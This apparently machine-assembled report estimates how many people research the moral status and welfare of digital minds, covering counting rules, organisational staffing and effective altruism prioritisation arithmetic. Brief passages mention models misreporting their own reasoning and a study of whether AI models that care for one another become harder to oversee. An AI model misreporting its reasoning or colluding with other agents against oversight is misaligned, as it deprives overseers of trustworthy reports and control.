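# How many people research the moral status of digital minds

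## The estimate of "a few dozen" and what it counts

The best-known estimate of the field's size is that, as of 2024, perhaps a few dozen people in the world were doing focused work on whether AI systems could matter morally for their own sake. It comes from *Understanding the moral status of digital minds*, a "problem profile" written by Cody Fenwick for 80,000 Hours. 80,000 Hours is a charity that advises people on how to do good with their careers. It belongs to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to find where time and money do the most good. The charity's profiles report how many people already work on a problem because a small number suggests that one more person could add a lot.

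A being has moral status if others owe it consideration for its own sake. Most people would say that a dog has moral status and a car doesn't, even though smashing the car may wrong its owner. A digital mind is an AI system, or a computer emulation of a brain, that shares important features with animal minds. The term applies whether or not the system is conscious, meaning that it feels like something to be that system. Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. Fenwick considers sentience the most plausible basis for moral status. Some philosophers think consciousness alone is enough, and others think a being with its own goals could have moral status without feeling anything.

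AI welfare is how well or badly things go for AI systems, if they have interests at all. AI companies often call it "model welfare", as Anthropic did when it announced a research programme on the subject in *Exploring model welfare*. In a 2020 survey of more than 1,000 professional philosophers, about 82 per cent denied, or leaned towards denying, that any AI system of the time was conscious. Nearly 40 per cent were inclined to think that some future systems would be conscious, and about 27 per cent were inclined to think that none would.

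### What the profile counts

Fenwick's summary, dated early 2024, puts the number of people known to 80,000 Hours at "maybe only a few dozen", counting only those who focus on the questions where an answer would make the most difference. The body of the article has nearly the same sentence, dated mid-2024. Neither passage names the people or explains how Fenwick reached the number, so it is the impression of a well-placed observer. The closest thing to a list comes much later, where Fenwick suggests eight researchers, at seven organisations, whom a newcomer might contact, but doesn't connect them to the count.

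Fenwick's original wording limits the "few dozen" to people 80,000 Hours knows of, so the estimate may miss researchers outside its circle, such as those who publish in Korean or in law journals. Fenwick also doesn't claim that these people work on the question full-time. Just before the second version of the figure, the article distinguishes people who work primarily on this problem from people who take it up alongside AI policy, misuse or catastrophic risk. The few dozen may include both groups or only the first.

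Fenwick writes in a footnote that many more scholars in philosophy and related fields have studied consciousness, the brain and the mind in ways that have some relevance. Fenwick leaves out this group, the largest exclusion, because their research often wasn't aimed at the "critical and action-relevant" problems that 80,000 Hours ranks highest. So the count depends on one organisation's ranking of questions as well as on what people research.

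Fenwick gives a fair idea of that ranking by citing research priorities from the philosophers Andreas Mogensen, Bradford Saad and Patrick Butlin. They want to know, among other things, how to assess AI systems for consciousness, what would indicate that a system has good or bad experiences, and what principles should govern the creation of digital minds. Fenwick would probably not count a philosopher who has spent thirty years on whether physical facts determine the facts about experience, although her work bears on all of these questions. Fenwick is also wary of people campaigning on behalf of AI systems at this stage, and it is unclear whether the few dozen would include the staff of an AI rights group.

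The estimate is also more than two years old, which matters when it is quoted as a current figure. Fenwick posted the article to the Effective Altruism Forum on 30 September 2024, under the title *Is understanding the moral status of digital minds a pressing world problem?*, and wrote that the problem did not yet have a full field devoted to it. In the audio version, Fenwick dates the count only to 2024 and adds that interest appears to be increasing. 80,000 Hours has since edited the written version to mention Eleos AI, a research nonprofit that launched in October 2024, and Kyle Fish, Anthropic's AI welfare researcher, but the count is still dated 2024.

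### Other published estimates

A similar number had come up the year before, in an interview that 80,000 Hours recorded in autumn 2023. The philosopher Jeff Sebo of New York University called the topic neglected, and the host, Luisa Rodriguez, said her understanding was that "tens of people at most" had thought about the question of AI sentience to date. Sebo used the number only conditionally in his reply, saying that if only tens of humans are working on the issue, it clearly deserves more priority than it gets.

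Taken literally, Rodriguez's figure is too low. A single report on consciousness in AI, published that August, had 19 authors, and the philosophers in the 2020 survey had all considered the question at least briefly. But she was speaking loosely, and if she meant people who had given the question sustained attention, her figure is consistent with Fenwick's.

The estimate first included the word "full-time" in May 2025. In *Digital sentience funding opportunities*, Zach Freitas-Groff, a grantmaker at Longview Philanthropy who posts as zdgroff (2025), announced new fellowships and grants and gave his personal reasons for working on the topic. One was that there were "only a few dozen people working full-time on these questions". He gave no list or method either. Longview's *Request for Proposals* later described the small number of people as the main bottleneck to progress, but gave no figure.

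In January 2026, Noah Birnbaum put the number at "likely fewer than 50 full-time workers" in *Laying Some Cause-Prioritization Groundwork for Digital Minds* (Birnbaum, 2026). He describes the post as a mix of his own views, his reading and conversations with others, and he lists the number of people in the area among his open questions. He had recently attended an Eleos AI conference on AI consciousness and welfare with about 150 people present, but he warned that the full-time equivalent was much lower.

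None of these figures rests on a list or a survey. Four people gave roughly the same estimate within about two and a half years, which is some evidence for it, since all of them were in a position to notice a field of several hundred full-time researchers. But they move in overlapping circles, and Birnbaum recommends the 80,000 Hours profile to his readers, so the later estimates may be partly based on the earlier ones. The estimates also don't show whether the field grew, because it is unclear how many of Fenwick's few dozen worked full-time. If many were part-time, a few dozen full-timers a year later would mean real growth, but if nearly all were full-time, the field may have hardly grown by January 2026.

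The existing lists serve other purposes. *Digital Minds in 2025*, a review of the year, mentions a workshop in Berkeley for about 30 "key thinkers in the field", a number that reflects whom the organisers invited. PRISM, a British charity concerned with artificial consciousness, publishes a directory, *Mapping the Field of Artificial Consciousness*, whose entries for academic institutes and nonprofits name about forty people. That is also a few dozen, but these are unlikely to be all the same people as in the estimate, because the directory includes directors of consciousness science centres, whose work Fenwick's footnote might well exclude, and the operations lead of a part-time research programme. Many entries also link to longer staff lists, and PRISM describes the directory as a first version with gaps.

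### Three counting rules

A firmer number requires a rule for who counts. A narrow rule includes only people whose whole job is the moral status or welfare of digital minds. A middle rule includes anyone whose main research topic is digital minds' moral status or welfare, whatever else they teach or manage. A broad rule includes anyone who has published on the topic. In a young field, many people count under one rule but not another.

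| Person | Narrow rule | Middle rule | Broad rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosopher of consciousness with one paper on AI | No | No | Yes |
| Interpretability researcher who studies introspection in models | Usually not | Depends on the aim of the research | Depends on what the papers discuss |
| Operations manager at an AI welfare nonprofit | Yes | No | No |
| Fellow on a three-month placement | Yes, for three months | Yes, for three months | Only after publishing |

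The philosopher is the simplest case and probably the one that affects the total most, because philosophy and neuroscience departments contain many people who could write one such paper. The broad rule also has to include sceptics, since a paper arguing that no computer could be conscious still addresses the question.

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside AI models, and some of them test introspection, a model's ability to report accurately on its own internal states. These tests might one day show whether to believe a model that describes itself as suffering. They also help catch models that misreport their reasoning, a safety problem that researchers can work on without any view about welfare. Introspection testing is work on digital sentience according to zdgroff, who lists it among the topics that Longview's fellowships could fund. Fenwick observes that interpretability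 research has mostly concerned model behaviour. One workable rule for borderline cases is to count a paper only if it discusses what the results mean for consciousness or moral status, though researchers could then be counted just for adding a paragraph on the subject.

The same difficulty arises inside companies. When Anthropic hired Fish, Transformer's *Anthropic has hired an 'AI welfare' researcher* described him as the company's only full-time employee on AI welfare, though other staff were also interested. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, Fish said he collaborated with other research teams at the company. The narrow rule counts Fish but none of those collaborators, while the broad rule could count every co-author.

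The operations manager passes the narrow rule but fails the middle and broad ones, so the broader counts do not include everyone in the narrow count. Whether to include her depends on what the number is for. She belongs in a count of the salaries the field supports, but not in a count of the people researching the problem.

Eleos AI, a small organisation at the centre of the field, has three or four people depending on who is counted, a difference of a third. Its founder, Robert Long, told 80,000 Hours in November 2025 that "we're three people", and Rodriguez used the same number in her summary of the episode. But Long went on to name three people he was then working with, which makes four including him. He may have left out himself, or he may have left out Larissa Schiavo, one of the three he named, who had worked with Eleos on communications and events.

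The narrow rule also excludes senior people such as Sebo, one of the best-known people in the field, because it requires someone's whole job to be on the topic. At the time of his interview, Sebo's main appointment was in environmental studies, and he also co-directed a programme on wild animal welfare. The middle rule excludes fewer academics, but applying it to someone like Sebo requires judging which of his several topics is the main one.

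The number of fellows depends on the period a count covers. If four fellows hold the same position in turn over a year, a count for the year includes all four, but a count on any given day includes only one. Some placements are also part-time. According to PRISM, associates at the Future Impact Group work eight or more hours a week. An associate who works only eight hours has another job or a degree to finish, and doesn't meet the narrow rule at any point in the placement.

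The published figures measure different things. Freitas-Groff and Birnbaum both speak of full-time work, so their figures are close to the narrow rule. Fenwick's count is nearer to the middle rule but includes only people who work on certain questions. Rodriguez refers to people who have "thought about" AI sentience, which on its face is wider than the broad rule.

### Headcount and full-time equivalents

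Even with the rule settled, a headcount counts someone who works on the subject one day a week the same as someone who works on it five. Full-time equivalents correct for this by converting total working time into a number of full-time jobs. Suppose a field has the following members over one year, with full-time work defined as 40 hours a week and the fellows arriving one after another.

| Group | People | Share of a full-time year each | Full-time equivalents |
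|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time researchers | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Operations manager | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Academics giving a quarter of their time | 8 | 0.25 | 2 |
| Associates giving 8 hours a week | 10 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Fellows on three-month placements | 4 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Total | 28 | | 11 |

Observers who agree on the facts could truthfully report 28 people, 11 full-time equivalents or, if they apply the narrow rule on a single day, 7 people (the five researchers, the manager and whichever fellow is in post).

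Headcount and full-time equivalents also respond differently to growth. If two of the academics go full-time, the field gains 1.5 full-time equivalents and its headcount stays at 28. If ten more associates join for eight hours a week, the headcount rises by more than a third but the working time rises by only two full-time equivalents. This difference matters to funders. *Digital Minds in 2025* describes Longview's career transition fellowships as supporting people moving into digital minds work full-time. If those people were already working on the subject in their spare hours, the fellowships could succeed completely without adding anyone to the headcount.

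## Growth since 2022 in nonprofits, universities and AI companies

Another way to estimate the field's size is to add up the people at each organisation, using staff profiles, job notices and announcements. This works poorly for 2022, because Eleos AI and several of the other organisations now devoted to the subject did not exist yet, and the people who studied it mostly had jobs that also covered other subjects. Before joining Eleos, for example, the philosopher Patrick Butlin worked at two Oxford research centres, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Global Priorities Institute, as he writes in *Patrick Butlin*, his mentor profile for the research training programme MATS. Both centres had broad research programmes, so counting all their staff would overstate the field's size. The question got a great deal of publicity in 2022, when Google fired Blake Lemoine, an engineer who had said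 that its LaMDA chatbot was sentient, but that doesn't show how many people were researching it.

Butlin led the 19-author report of August 2023 with Robert Long, who later founded Eleos. The team took scientific theories of consciousness, worked out what features a conscious system would have if each theory were true, and checked AI systems for those "indicator properties". They found no obvious technical barrier to building systems with these properties (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, 2026). All 19 pass the broad counting rule, but few would have passed the middle one, because their main research was on other topics. For example, Yoshua Bengio was best known for deep learning, and Chris Frith had spent his career studying the human brain.

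### The first dedicated posts

In 2024 Eleos and Anthropic created jobs that clearly meet the narrow rule. Kyle Fish co-founded Eleos that year and joined Anthropic's alignment science team in mid-September, a month before Eleos launched publicly. He told Transformer that his job at Anthropic was to investigate "model welfare" and what companies should do about it. Fish had previously worked on vaccines, so he was new to the field in 2024.

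Google DeepMind advertised a research scientist job the same autumn, covering "machine cognition, consciousness and multi-agent systems". Multi-agent systems, in which several AI programs interact, are a large subject of their own, so whoever took the job could have spent most of their time on them.

The evidence from OpenAI was weaker. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, a report that Fish, Long and others published that autumn, argued that some AI systems might realistically be conscious or "robustly agentic" in the near future. Its acknowledgements include two OpenAI employees, one of whom had spoken publicly about the importance of AI welfare, but this doesn't show that either of them worked on the subject as part of their job.

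### Hires, money and a closure in 2025

Eleos hired Butlin, who had been in the field for years, from Oxford and Rosie Campbell from OpenAI. Campbell had worked there on policy for the most advanced models, including tests for dangerous capabilities, according to MATS's *Rosie Campbell*. She was new to the field, since Long told 80,000 Hours that she had known little about AI welfare before she began writing about it and talking to him.

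Long also described the January workshop in Berkeley, for about 30 people, as an attempt to gather "the people who are thinking about this in similar ways". The guest list therefore reflects one school of thought and probably included few sceptics. Eleos meant its November conference to reach beyond this group to policy specialists, academics and neuroscientists who were new to the topic, which helps explain why about 150 people came. Such newcomers usually return to their own research afterwards, so attendance probably overstates the number of people researching the topic.

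Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures and The Navigation Fund formed the Digital Sentience Consortium to fund work on AI consciousness, sentience and moral status. *Digital Minds in 2025* describes the consortium's funding call as the first large-scale one specifically for such work. It offered research fellowships, fellowships for people changing career, and grants for applied projects in areas such as law and public communication. The call is good evidence of demand for researchers but weaker evidence of how many there are, since people changing career join the field only after they win an award and take it up.

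PRISM, the Partnership for Research into Sentient Machines, launched the same year with seed funding from the company Conscium. It then released its directory of the field, which can't show growth because there was no earlier version to compare it with.

The Global Priorities Institute closed in 2025, which offsets one of that year's launches. Its website still has two sections of research on digital minds. AI for Animals renamed itself Sentient Futures and widened its remit to include digital minds, so it should not be counted as a new group.

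### New posts and placements in 2026

Lucius Caviola, an assistant professor at the University of Cambridge, started Cambridge Digital Minds early in 2026 to study the social, ethical and governance implications of digital minds. "We want to build the field now," he said in the announcement by Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity. The university's *Postdoctoral Research Associate In Digital Minds (Fixed Term)* advertised a full-time, two-year research post under him, starting in May. The researcher would study how ordinary people perceive AI consciousness and what leads them to attribute moral status to AI systems. Because this is research on human psychology, it might not count under a strict reading of the counting rules.

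Cambridge's residential fellowship had 15 places and ran from 3 to 9 August. Fifteen people working for a week do less than a third of what one person does in a full-time year, so the fellowship matters more for recruiting researchers than for the research done during it.

Dillon Plunkett became chief scientist of the nonprofit Eleos AI Research early in the year and leads its experimental work on AI sentience and wellbeing. By June, Eleos was also advertising for a head of operations and at least two research scientists. It offered the scientists between $201,634 and $428,982 a year, depending on seniority, for work such as testing whether language models can introspect and evaluating new models before release. Even three hires would be a large expansion for an organisation of about five people, but it is unclear whether Eleos filled the posts.

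New York University's Center for Mind, Ethics, and Policy, which Jeff Sebo directs, was also hiring a full-time researcher to manage projects and a part-time research scholar, according to The Digital Minds Newsletter, which published *Digital Minds in 2025*. Both jobs covered biological as well as digital minds, so neither meets the narrow rule. Cameron Berg founded Reciprocal Research, a nonprofit for experimental work on AI consciousness.

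Much of the year's activity consisted of temporary placements, in which a newcomer works on a project under an experienced mentor:

- MATS, which trains researchers in AI safety, took on Campbell, Plunkett and Butlin as mentors for the summer and autumn. In the plan for Plunkett's group, MATS's *Dillon Plunkett*, one suggested question is when the preferences that models report diverge from those they reveal in their choices. MATS's *Rosie Campbell (Eleos)* seeks generalists to run events and help with communications and operations. Campbell's fellows could pass the narrow rule during their placements but would fail the middle one.
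- SPAR, a mentoring programme for AI safety research, offered autumn projects on self-awareness in language models and on open questions in AI welfare, as The Digital Minds Newsletter reported in June. Sebo's centre had two earlier SPAR projects, on legal personhood and economic rights for digital minds.
- The Future Impact Group supported projects with mentors from Eleos, Anthropic, New York University and several other institutions. It also partnered with Longview on career development fellowships, part of a second funding round that closed in July.

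Programme totals can overstate the number of people researching the moral status of digital minds. Sentient Futures brought together more than 120 mentors and mentees for its first "project incubator", but only some of their 50 projects concerned AI consciousness or welfare.

### Staffing at the AI companies

Anthropic has the most visible programme, but its size is hard to establish. In 2025 the company advertised for a second specialist, at a salary of $315,000 to $340,000, in a job posting titled *Research Engineer / Scientist, Model Welfare*. The duties included improving welfare assessments of new models and developing ways for models to end distressing interactions. Observer's *Anthropic Is Hiring Researchers to Study A.I. Consciousness and Welfare* also said the company was looking for "another full-time employee". By July 2026 the Washington Post was calling Fish Anthropic's head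 of model welfare, in an article quoted in beSpacific's *They built the world's most powerful AI*. His job title suggests that he has staff, but Anthropic does not appear to have published how many.

In 2026 the company assessed the welfare of Claude Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and several other models, which suggests that more than one person did the work. But the company may not have a large welfare team, because the job notice describes frequent collaboration with other research teams, and Eleos carried out some of the evaluations.

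The study by Cassel and colleagues shows how hard the line is to draw. They placed five AI models in seven simulated workplaces and recorded how each model treated other AI agents. In one test, a hostile reviewer insulted a coding agent, and the researchers checked whether the model managing that agent comforted it. They were studying AI welfare, but also the safety question of whether models that care about one another would be harder to oversee. Two of the three researchers came through the Anthropic Fellows Program, a temporary research program for which Anthropic lists Fish among many possible mentors. The researchers thank Fish for his input, but he isn't a co-author. A count of Anthropic's permanent welfare staff might include none of the three researchers.

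Several Google DeepMind researchers write about AI consciousness. In 2026 Adam Bales and Iason Gabriel released a paper on how societies might handle deep disagreement over whether AI systems are conscious, and their colleague Murray Shanahan has spoken publicly on the subject. According to a Financial Times report relayed by Futurism, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have hired experts in fields such as psychology, philosophy and ethics to research machine consciousness and AI welfare. It is unclear how many such experts DeepMind and Meta have, or how much of their time they spend on welfare.

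There is less evidence about OpenAI and Microsoft. The 2024 acknowledgement of two OpenAI employees is too old to support a current figure. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, opposes model welfare work in *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (2026), but we can't tell from this whether anyone at the company studies the question.

### Why announcements overstate growth

Many of these announcements concern the same people, and the five moves described here added nobody to the field. Fish, a welfare researcher, moved from Eleos to Anthropic. Eleos hired Butlin, a philosopher who had worked at Oxford. Plunkett had been an Anthropic Fellow and a postdoctoral researcher before he joined Eleos, according to MATS's *Dillon Plunkett*, so counting every fellowship and appointment would count him twice. Berg and Caviola had both published on digital minds before they founded their organisations.

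When a researcher changes employers, the field can still grow if the old employer hires a replacement. Eleos recruited after Fish left. The Global Priorities Institute closed, so it could not replace Butlin. But his move may have increased the time he spends on AI welfare, which would add to the field's total working hours but not to its number of researchers.

*Digital Minds in 2025* lists Joe Carlsmith's appointment among Anthropic's steps on model welfare, since he is a philosopher who has written about whether AI systems could be owed moral concern. But in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) describes his role as helping to design Claude's "character/constitution/spec", the documents and training goals that shape how the model behaves. That work involves welfare, because Claude's constitution discusses the model's possible moral status, but it also covers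 honesty, safety and usefulness, so he doesn't count under the narrow rule and probably doesn't under the middle one.

Vacancies also make the field look larger than it is. A single job can produce a notice, a news story about the notice and an announcement of the person hired, and the first two appear even if nobody gets the job. Fellowships are reported when they start but usually not when they end, so a running total of placements doesn't fall when fellows leave.

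### A count by organisation

Eleos's staff count is uncertain, even though the organisation is well documented. Plunkett's arrival raised it from three or four in late 2025 to four or five by mid-2026. Both ranges depend on whether Larissa Schiavo, who may have been a contractor, counts as staff. Neither includes Kathleen Finlinson, whom Long credited with getting the organisation started but did not name as a current colleague. *Eleos AI Research*, a listing on the jobs site Built In, gives four employees.

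In the table below, the low figure for each organisation includes only people who fairly clearly meet the rule, and the high figure adds those who might. Anthropic's high figure is a guess that allows for Fish, for the post advertised in 2025 and for two later hires. The Sentience Institute studies public attitudes to AI, so its three researchers meet the rule only if that work counts. Rethink Priorities has a team that estimates how likely AI systems are to be conscious. The row for book authors covers seven people who published or drafted books mainly about AI welfare in 2025 and 2026: Leonard Dung, Nathan Rourke, Simon Goldstein, Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, Geoff Keeling, Winnie Street and Soenke Ziesche. Their low figure is zero because the subject of a book may not be its author's main subject.

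The totals are 6 to 20 people under the narrow rule and 7 to 31 under the middle rule. The narrow range is lower than "a few dozen people working full-time". It could easily be too low, because it leaves out temporary fellows, unfilled vacancies at Eleos, OpenAI, Microsoft and anyone whose employer hasn't announced them. The middle range probably misses more people, since academics can make digital minds their main topic without joining any of these organisations or writing a book. The totals also exclude the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, because it mainly investigates how consciousness arises and whether machines could have it.

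**Estimated staffing in 2026, from the latest evidence for each organisation**

| Organisation | Date of evidence | Narrow rule | Middle rule | Documented or inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eleos AI | June 2026 | 4–5 | 3–4 | Names documented; Schiavo's status and Campbell's research share inferred |
| Anthropic | July 2026 | 1–4 | 1–4 | Fish documented; others inferred |
| Google DeepMind | June 2026 | 0–1 | 0–3 | Names documented; main topics and any full-time post inferred |
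| Meta | 2026 | 0–1 | 0–1 | Hiring reported; number inferred |
| Rethink Priorities | June 2026 | 0–2 | 1–2 | Names documented; working time inferred |
| Cambridge Digital Minds | May 2026 | 0–1 | 1–2 | Caviola documented; postdoctoral appointment inferred |
| NYU Center for Mind, Ethics, and Policy | Early 2026 | 0 | 0–3 | Sebo and two vacancies documented; main topics and appointments inferred |
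| Reciprocal Research | June 2026 | 1 | 1 | Berg documented; working time inferred |
| Sentience Institute | Early 2026 | 0–3 | 0–3 | Names documented; relevance and working time inferred |
| PRISM | June 2026 | 0–2 | 0–1 | Activities documented; staffing inferred |
| Book authors not counted above | 2025–26 | 0 | 0–7 | Books documented; main topics inferred |
| OpenAI | 2024 | No estimate | No estimate | Two interested employees documented |
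| Microsoft | September 2026 | No estimate | No estimate | Suleyman's opposition documented |
| **Total** | | **6–20** | **7–31** | **Mostly inferred at the upper end** |

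## How a small headcount becomes an argument for joining the field

A small field is a reason to join only in combination with other claims. The argument that effective altruists build on the "few dozen" has four premises:

1. The problem is large, so solving it would do a great deal of good.
2. More work would make progress on it.
3. Few people work on it now.
4. Returns diminish as people join, so each newcomer tends to achieve less than the one before.

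If all four hold, one more person would do an unusual amount of good. The small headcount alone isn't a reason to join, because a topic can also have few researchers when it is unimportant.

80,000 Hours says in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* that returns diminish because people take the best opportunities first, leaving harder or less useful work for those who join later. The charity adds that neglect is a good sign only when it happens for bad reasons. One bad reason is that most people don't value those who would benefit. The charity believes this is true of future generations. Digital minds are an obvious candidate too, if any of them turn out to have interests.

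### The three factors

Holden Karnofsky developed the framework behind this argument around 2013, according to *ITN framework*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum. The initials stand for importance, tractability and neglectedness. Owen Cotton-Barratt gave it a quantitative form in late 2014, and 80,000 Hours adopted his version, in which the good done per extra person is the product of three factors:

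- Scale = good done ÷ share of the problem solved
- Solvability = share of the problem solved ÷ proportional increase in effort
- Neglectedness = proportional increase in effort ÷ extra person

Multiplying these factors together cancels the share of the problem solved and the proportional increase in effort, leaving the good done per extra person.

Neglectedness is the easiest factor to calculate. If N people already work on a problem, one more person increases the effort by 1/N, and that fraction is the problem's neglectedness.

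Solvability is much harder to estimate because it requires a forecast. 80,000 Hours replaced a qualitative score in 2017 with the share of the problem that doubling the resources would solve. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* explains that this share might be 10 to 100 per cent where progress is easy and 1 per cent where it is slow.

The headcount in this framework usually covers only people deliberately working on the problem, which fits Fenwick's decision to leave out the many philosophers of mind whose research is merely relevant. But if those philosophers already produce most of the progress, doubling the number of dedicated researchers will achieve less, so 80,000 Hours would lower the solvability score.

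### Logarithmic returns

Diminishing returns lead to the same result. 80,000 Hours thinks returns most likely diminish logarithmically, which means that each doubling of a field produces the same amount of progress. If two problems are equally solvable, 36 people joining a field of 36 would achieve as much as 1,000 people joining a field of 1,000.

Let P(N) be the share of the problem that N people solve, and suppose that P(N) = k ln N. Here ln is the natural logarithm and k is a constant that is larger for easier problems. One more person then adds

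P(N + 1) − P(N) = k ln(1 + 1/N) ≈ k/N

The approximation is close except in very small fields. With 36 people, the logarithm is 0.0274 and 1/N is 0.0278. Doubling the field adds k ln 2, so we can calculate k from an estimate of solvability. If doubling would solve 1 per cent of the problem, one more person would solve about 0.04 per cent of it in a field of 36 and about 0.0014 per cent in a field of 1,000.

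This curve can't be right at the extremes, because it is undefined for a field with no researchers and implies that enough of them would solve more than the whole problem. 80,000 Hours also allows that returns might increase at very small scales, for example if the first few researchers needed one another to get anything done. A field of a few dozen people might be small enough for that to matter.

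### What one more person adds

Suppose "a few dozen" means 36 people. One more person then adds 2.8 per cent to the field. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, part of its 2026 career guide, puts the number of people working on AI alignment and control at around 1,000. They try to make AI systems act as intended and to prevent disaster if the systems don't. One more person adds 0.1 per cent to that field. If the two problems were equally large and equally solvable, joining the smaller field would do about 28 times as much good as joining the larger one.

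| People already in the field | Increase from one more person | Advantage over a field of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 2.8% | 28 times |
| 100 | 1% | 10 times |
| 200 | 0.5% | 5 times |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | None |

If the true count were 200, the "few dozen" estimate would be far too low, but a newcomer would still do five times as much good as they would in AI safety, other things being equal.

The comparison could also understate the advantage. The figure of 1,000 is based on a 2025 analysis that estimated about 600 technical and 500 nontechnical researchers, all full-time, whereas nobody knows how many of the few dozen are full-time. The narrow count of 6 to 20 people is a closer match and gives an advantage of 50 to 167 times. 80,000 Hours would be wary of such large numbers, since obscure problems usually attract somebody it hasn't heard of. The size of the larger field is also debatable.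 80,000 Hours' *Our list of the most pressing world problems* estimates that fewer than 10,000 people work on reducing AI risks in general.

To compare problems, 80,000 Hours converts ratios like these into points, with two points for every factor of ten. A 28-fold advantage adds 2.9 points. The charity is reasonably confident that one problem ranks above another only when their total scores differ by at least four points, and it considers a gap of three or less a close call. So even if the headcount of 36 were exactly right, it wouldn't be enough on its own to decide which field to join.

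### Uncertainty about scale

Mistakes in the headcount matter much less than uncertainty about scale. Fenwick thinks the problem is plausibly similar in scale to factory farming. If today's efforts had good effects lasting thousands or millions of years, the problem would be comparable in scale to existential risks, which threaten human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential. But Fenwick puts the chance of such long-lasting effects at no more than 1 in 1,000.

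That is an upper limit, so the true chance could be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. The long-term value of the work is 100 times greater at the first figure than at the second, whereas using a headcount of 200 instead of 36 changes it by a factor of less than six.

The case for joining the field may hold even if the chance of lasting influence is only 1 in 1,000. Fenwick cites an estimate that puts the maximum number of future human lives at 10^43 and the maximum number of human-like digital minds at 10^58, which is 10^15 times as many. With numbers this large, even a tiny chance of lasting influence can account for most of the work's expected value, which Fenwick suggests could match or exceed that of some work on existential risks. But Fenwick warns against putting much weight on the population figures, and wouldn't be surprised if 80,000 Hours changed its mind in either direction. Given this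 uncertainty, whether the field has 36 people or 200 is unlikely to change the conclusion.

A more modest doubt about scale is that today's work would achieve little if humanity one day went through a "long reflection", a period of careful thought about its values, and then treated digital minds well regardless of what people believe now. *Is AI welfare work puntable?* argues that this possibility reduces the value of current work only a few-fold, because values might become fixed before any such period or might never become fixed. A few-fold reduction is about as large as the plausible error in the headcount.

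Another possible mistake is to measure the scale of one problem but count only the people working on a narrower one. Fenwick's case for a large scale includes the danger that people will wrongly believe AI systems have moral status, give them freedom and lose control of them. Many AI safety researchers already work on loss of control. Anyone who includes that danger in the scale but counts only the few dozen people studying moral status will make the problem look more neglected than it is.

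### Why 80,000 Hours calls it an emerging priority

The top three problems in 80,000 Hours' career guide are loss of control of advanced AI, AI-enabled concentration of power and engineered pandemics. The number of people working on each problem can't explain this ranking. On headcount alone, the moral status of digital minds should rank well above AI control, and the guide gives similar figures for digital minds and concentration of power. It says that tens of people focus directly on concentration of power and that only "a handful" work on how to treat digital minds.

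The difference is that the charity is less sure what the problem is and what to do about it. 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems*, from June 2025, places digital minds among the "emerging priorities", issues that are more speculative for now but could become critical as AI develops. 80,000 Hours also mentioned underdeveloped solutions and a shortage of roles when it introduced the audio version of Fenwick's article. The arithmetic above applies less well when roles are scarce, since someone who can't find a post may add nothing to the 36.

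The career guide calls these issues "emerging" but recommends them ahead of factory farming, global health and climate change. It suggests that "the right person" could do even more good by pioneering one of them than by working on a top-three problem. 80,000 Hours allows up to four points for personal fit, which is a factor of 100, so a person's suitability for one field over the other can outweigh a 28-fold advantage from the headcount.

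### The debate over 5 per cent

The calculations so far concern the next person to join. In July 2024 the Effective Altruism Forum spent a week debating a much bigger expansion, under the proposition that AI welfare should be "an EA priority". Toby's *Announcing AI Welfare Debate Week (July 1-7)* defined this as receiving 5 per cent of the movement's unrestricted talent and 5 per cent of its unrestricted funding, meaning the people and money that could go to whichever cause seems best.

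*Making AI welfare an EA priority requires justifications* (JWS, 2024) estimates that making AI welfare a priority in effective altruism would take about 449 people, or five per cent of the movement. As a rough count of the movement, it uses the 8,983 lifetime members of Giving What We Can, an organisation whose members pledge part of their income to charity.

One commenter objected that many of these members are retired or contribute by donating, so they aren't available to work. Survey data implied that around 1,300 people worked in effective altruism organisations, which put the target at about 67. Including people who do such work elsewhere raised the target to at most 114, which the commenter still thought was too high for researchers, because many of those counted do operations and similar jobs.

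| Who counts as the movement's talent | 5% target | Multiple of a field of 36 | Increase from one more person at the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff of effective altruism organisations | 67 | 1.9 | 1.5% |
| Everyone doing direct work | 114 | 3.2 | 0.9% |
| All Giving What We Can lifetime members | 449 | 12.5 | 0.2% |

All three targets are larger than the existing field. If everyone in a field of 36 belonged to the effective altruism movement, the movement would need 31 more people to reach 67 and 413 more to reach 449. But some people in the field have no connection to effective altruism and wouldn't count towards its 5 per cent. If only half belonged, the movement would need 49 more people to reach the lowest target.

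The case for each further recruit also weakens as the field grows. On headcount alone, a person joining a field of 449 does about a twelfth as much good as one joining a field of 36, but still about twice as much as one joining a field of 1,000. The logarithmic model would therefore favour recruiting well past 449, but it assumes newcomers can find useful work. One commenter who considered AI welfare important doubted that the field had the training routes or the strategy to absorb $50 million a year in new funding, and thought so much money could easily make things worse.

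The proposition covers only "unrestricted" talent, which could make the target much smaller. A participant in *AI Welfare Debate Week* pointed out that if only 10 per cent of the movement's talent is unrestricted, the target is 0.5 per cent of the total. That is about seven of the 1,300 staff, and the movement may well have had that many working on AI welfare already. Another suggestion was to start with about 45 people by the middle of 2025 and add more only while each position remained a good use of talent.

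*AI Welfare Debate Week retrospective* reports that votes fell right across the scale. The votes are hard to interpret because someone who wanted to give AI welfare 3 per cent might disagree with the proposition as strongly as someone who wanted to give it nothing. The headcount did not divide people. JWS wrote that "everyone agrees it's neglected" and was happy for a few researchers to receive funding, but doubted that more work would make enough progress to justify taking hundreds of people from other causes.

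## Objections to reading the small number as an opportunity

The headcount argument assumes that people have overlooked the moral status of digital minds. They may instead have considered working on it and decided not to, and there are some good reasons for that choice.

### Whether anyone can answer the question

Philosophers have argued about consciousness for centuries without agreeing on what it is. A few dozen more people probably won't settle the question, and the field may be small because most researchers recognize this and work on other problems.

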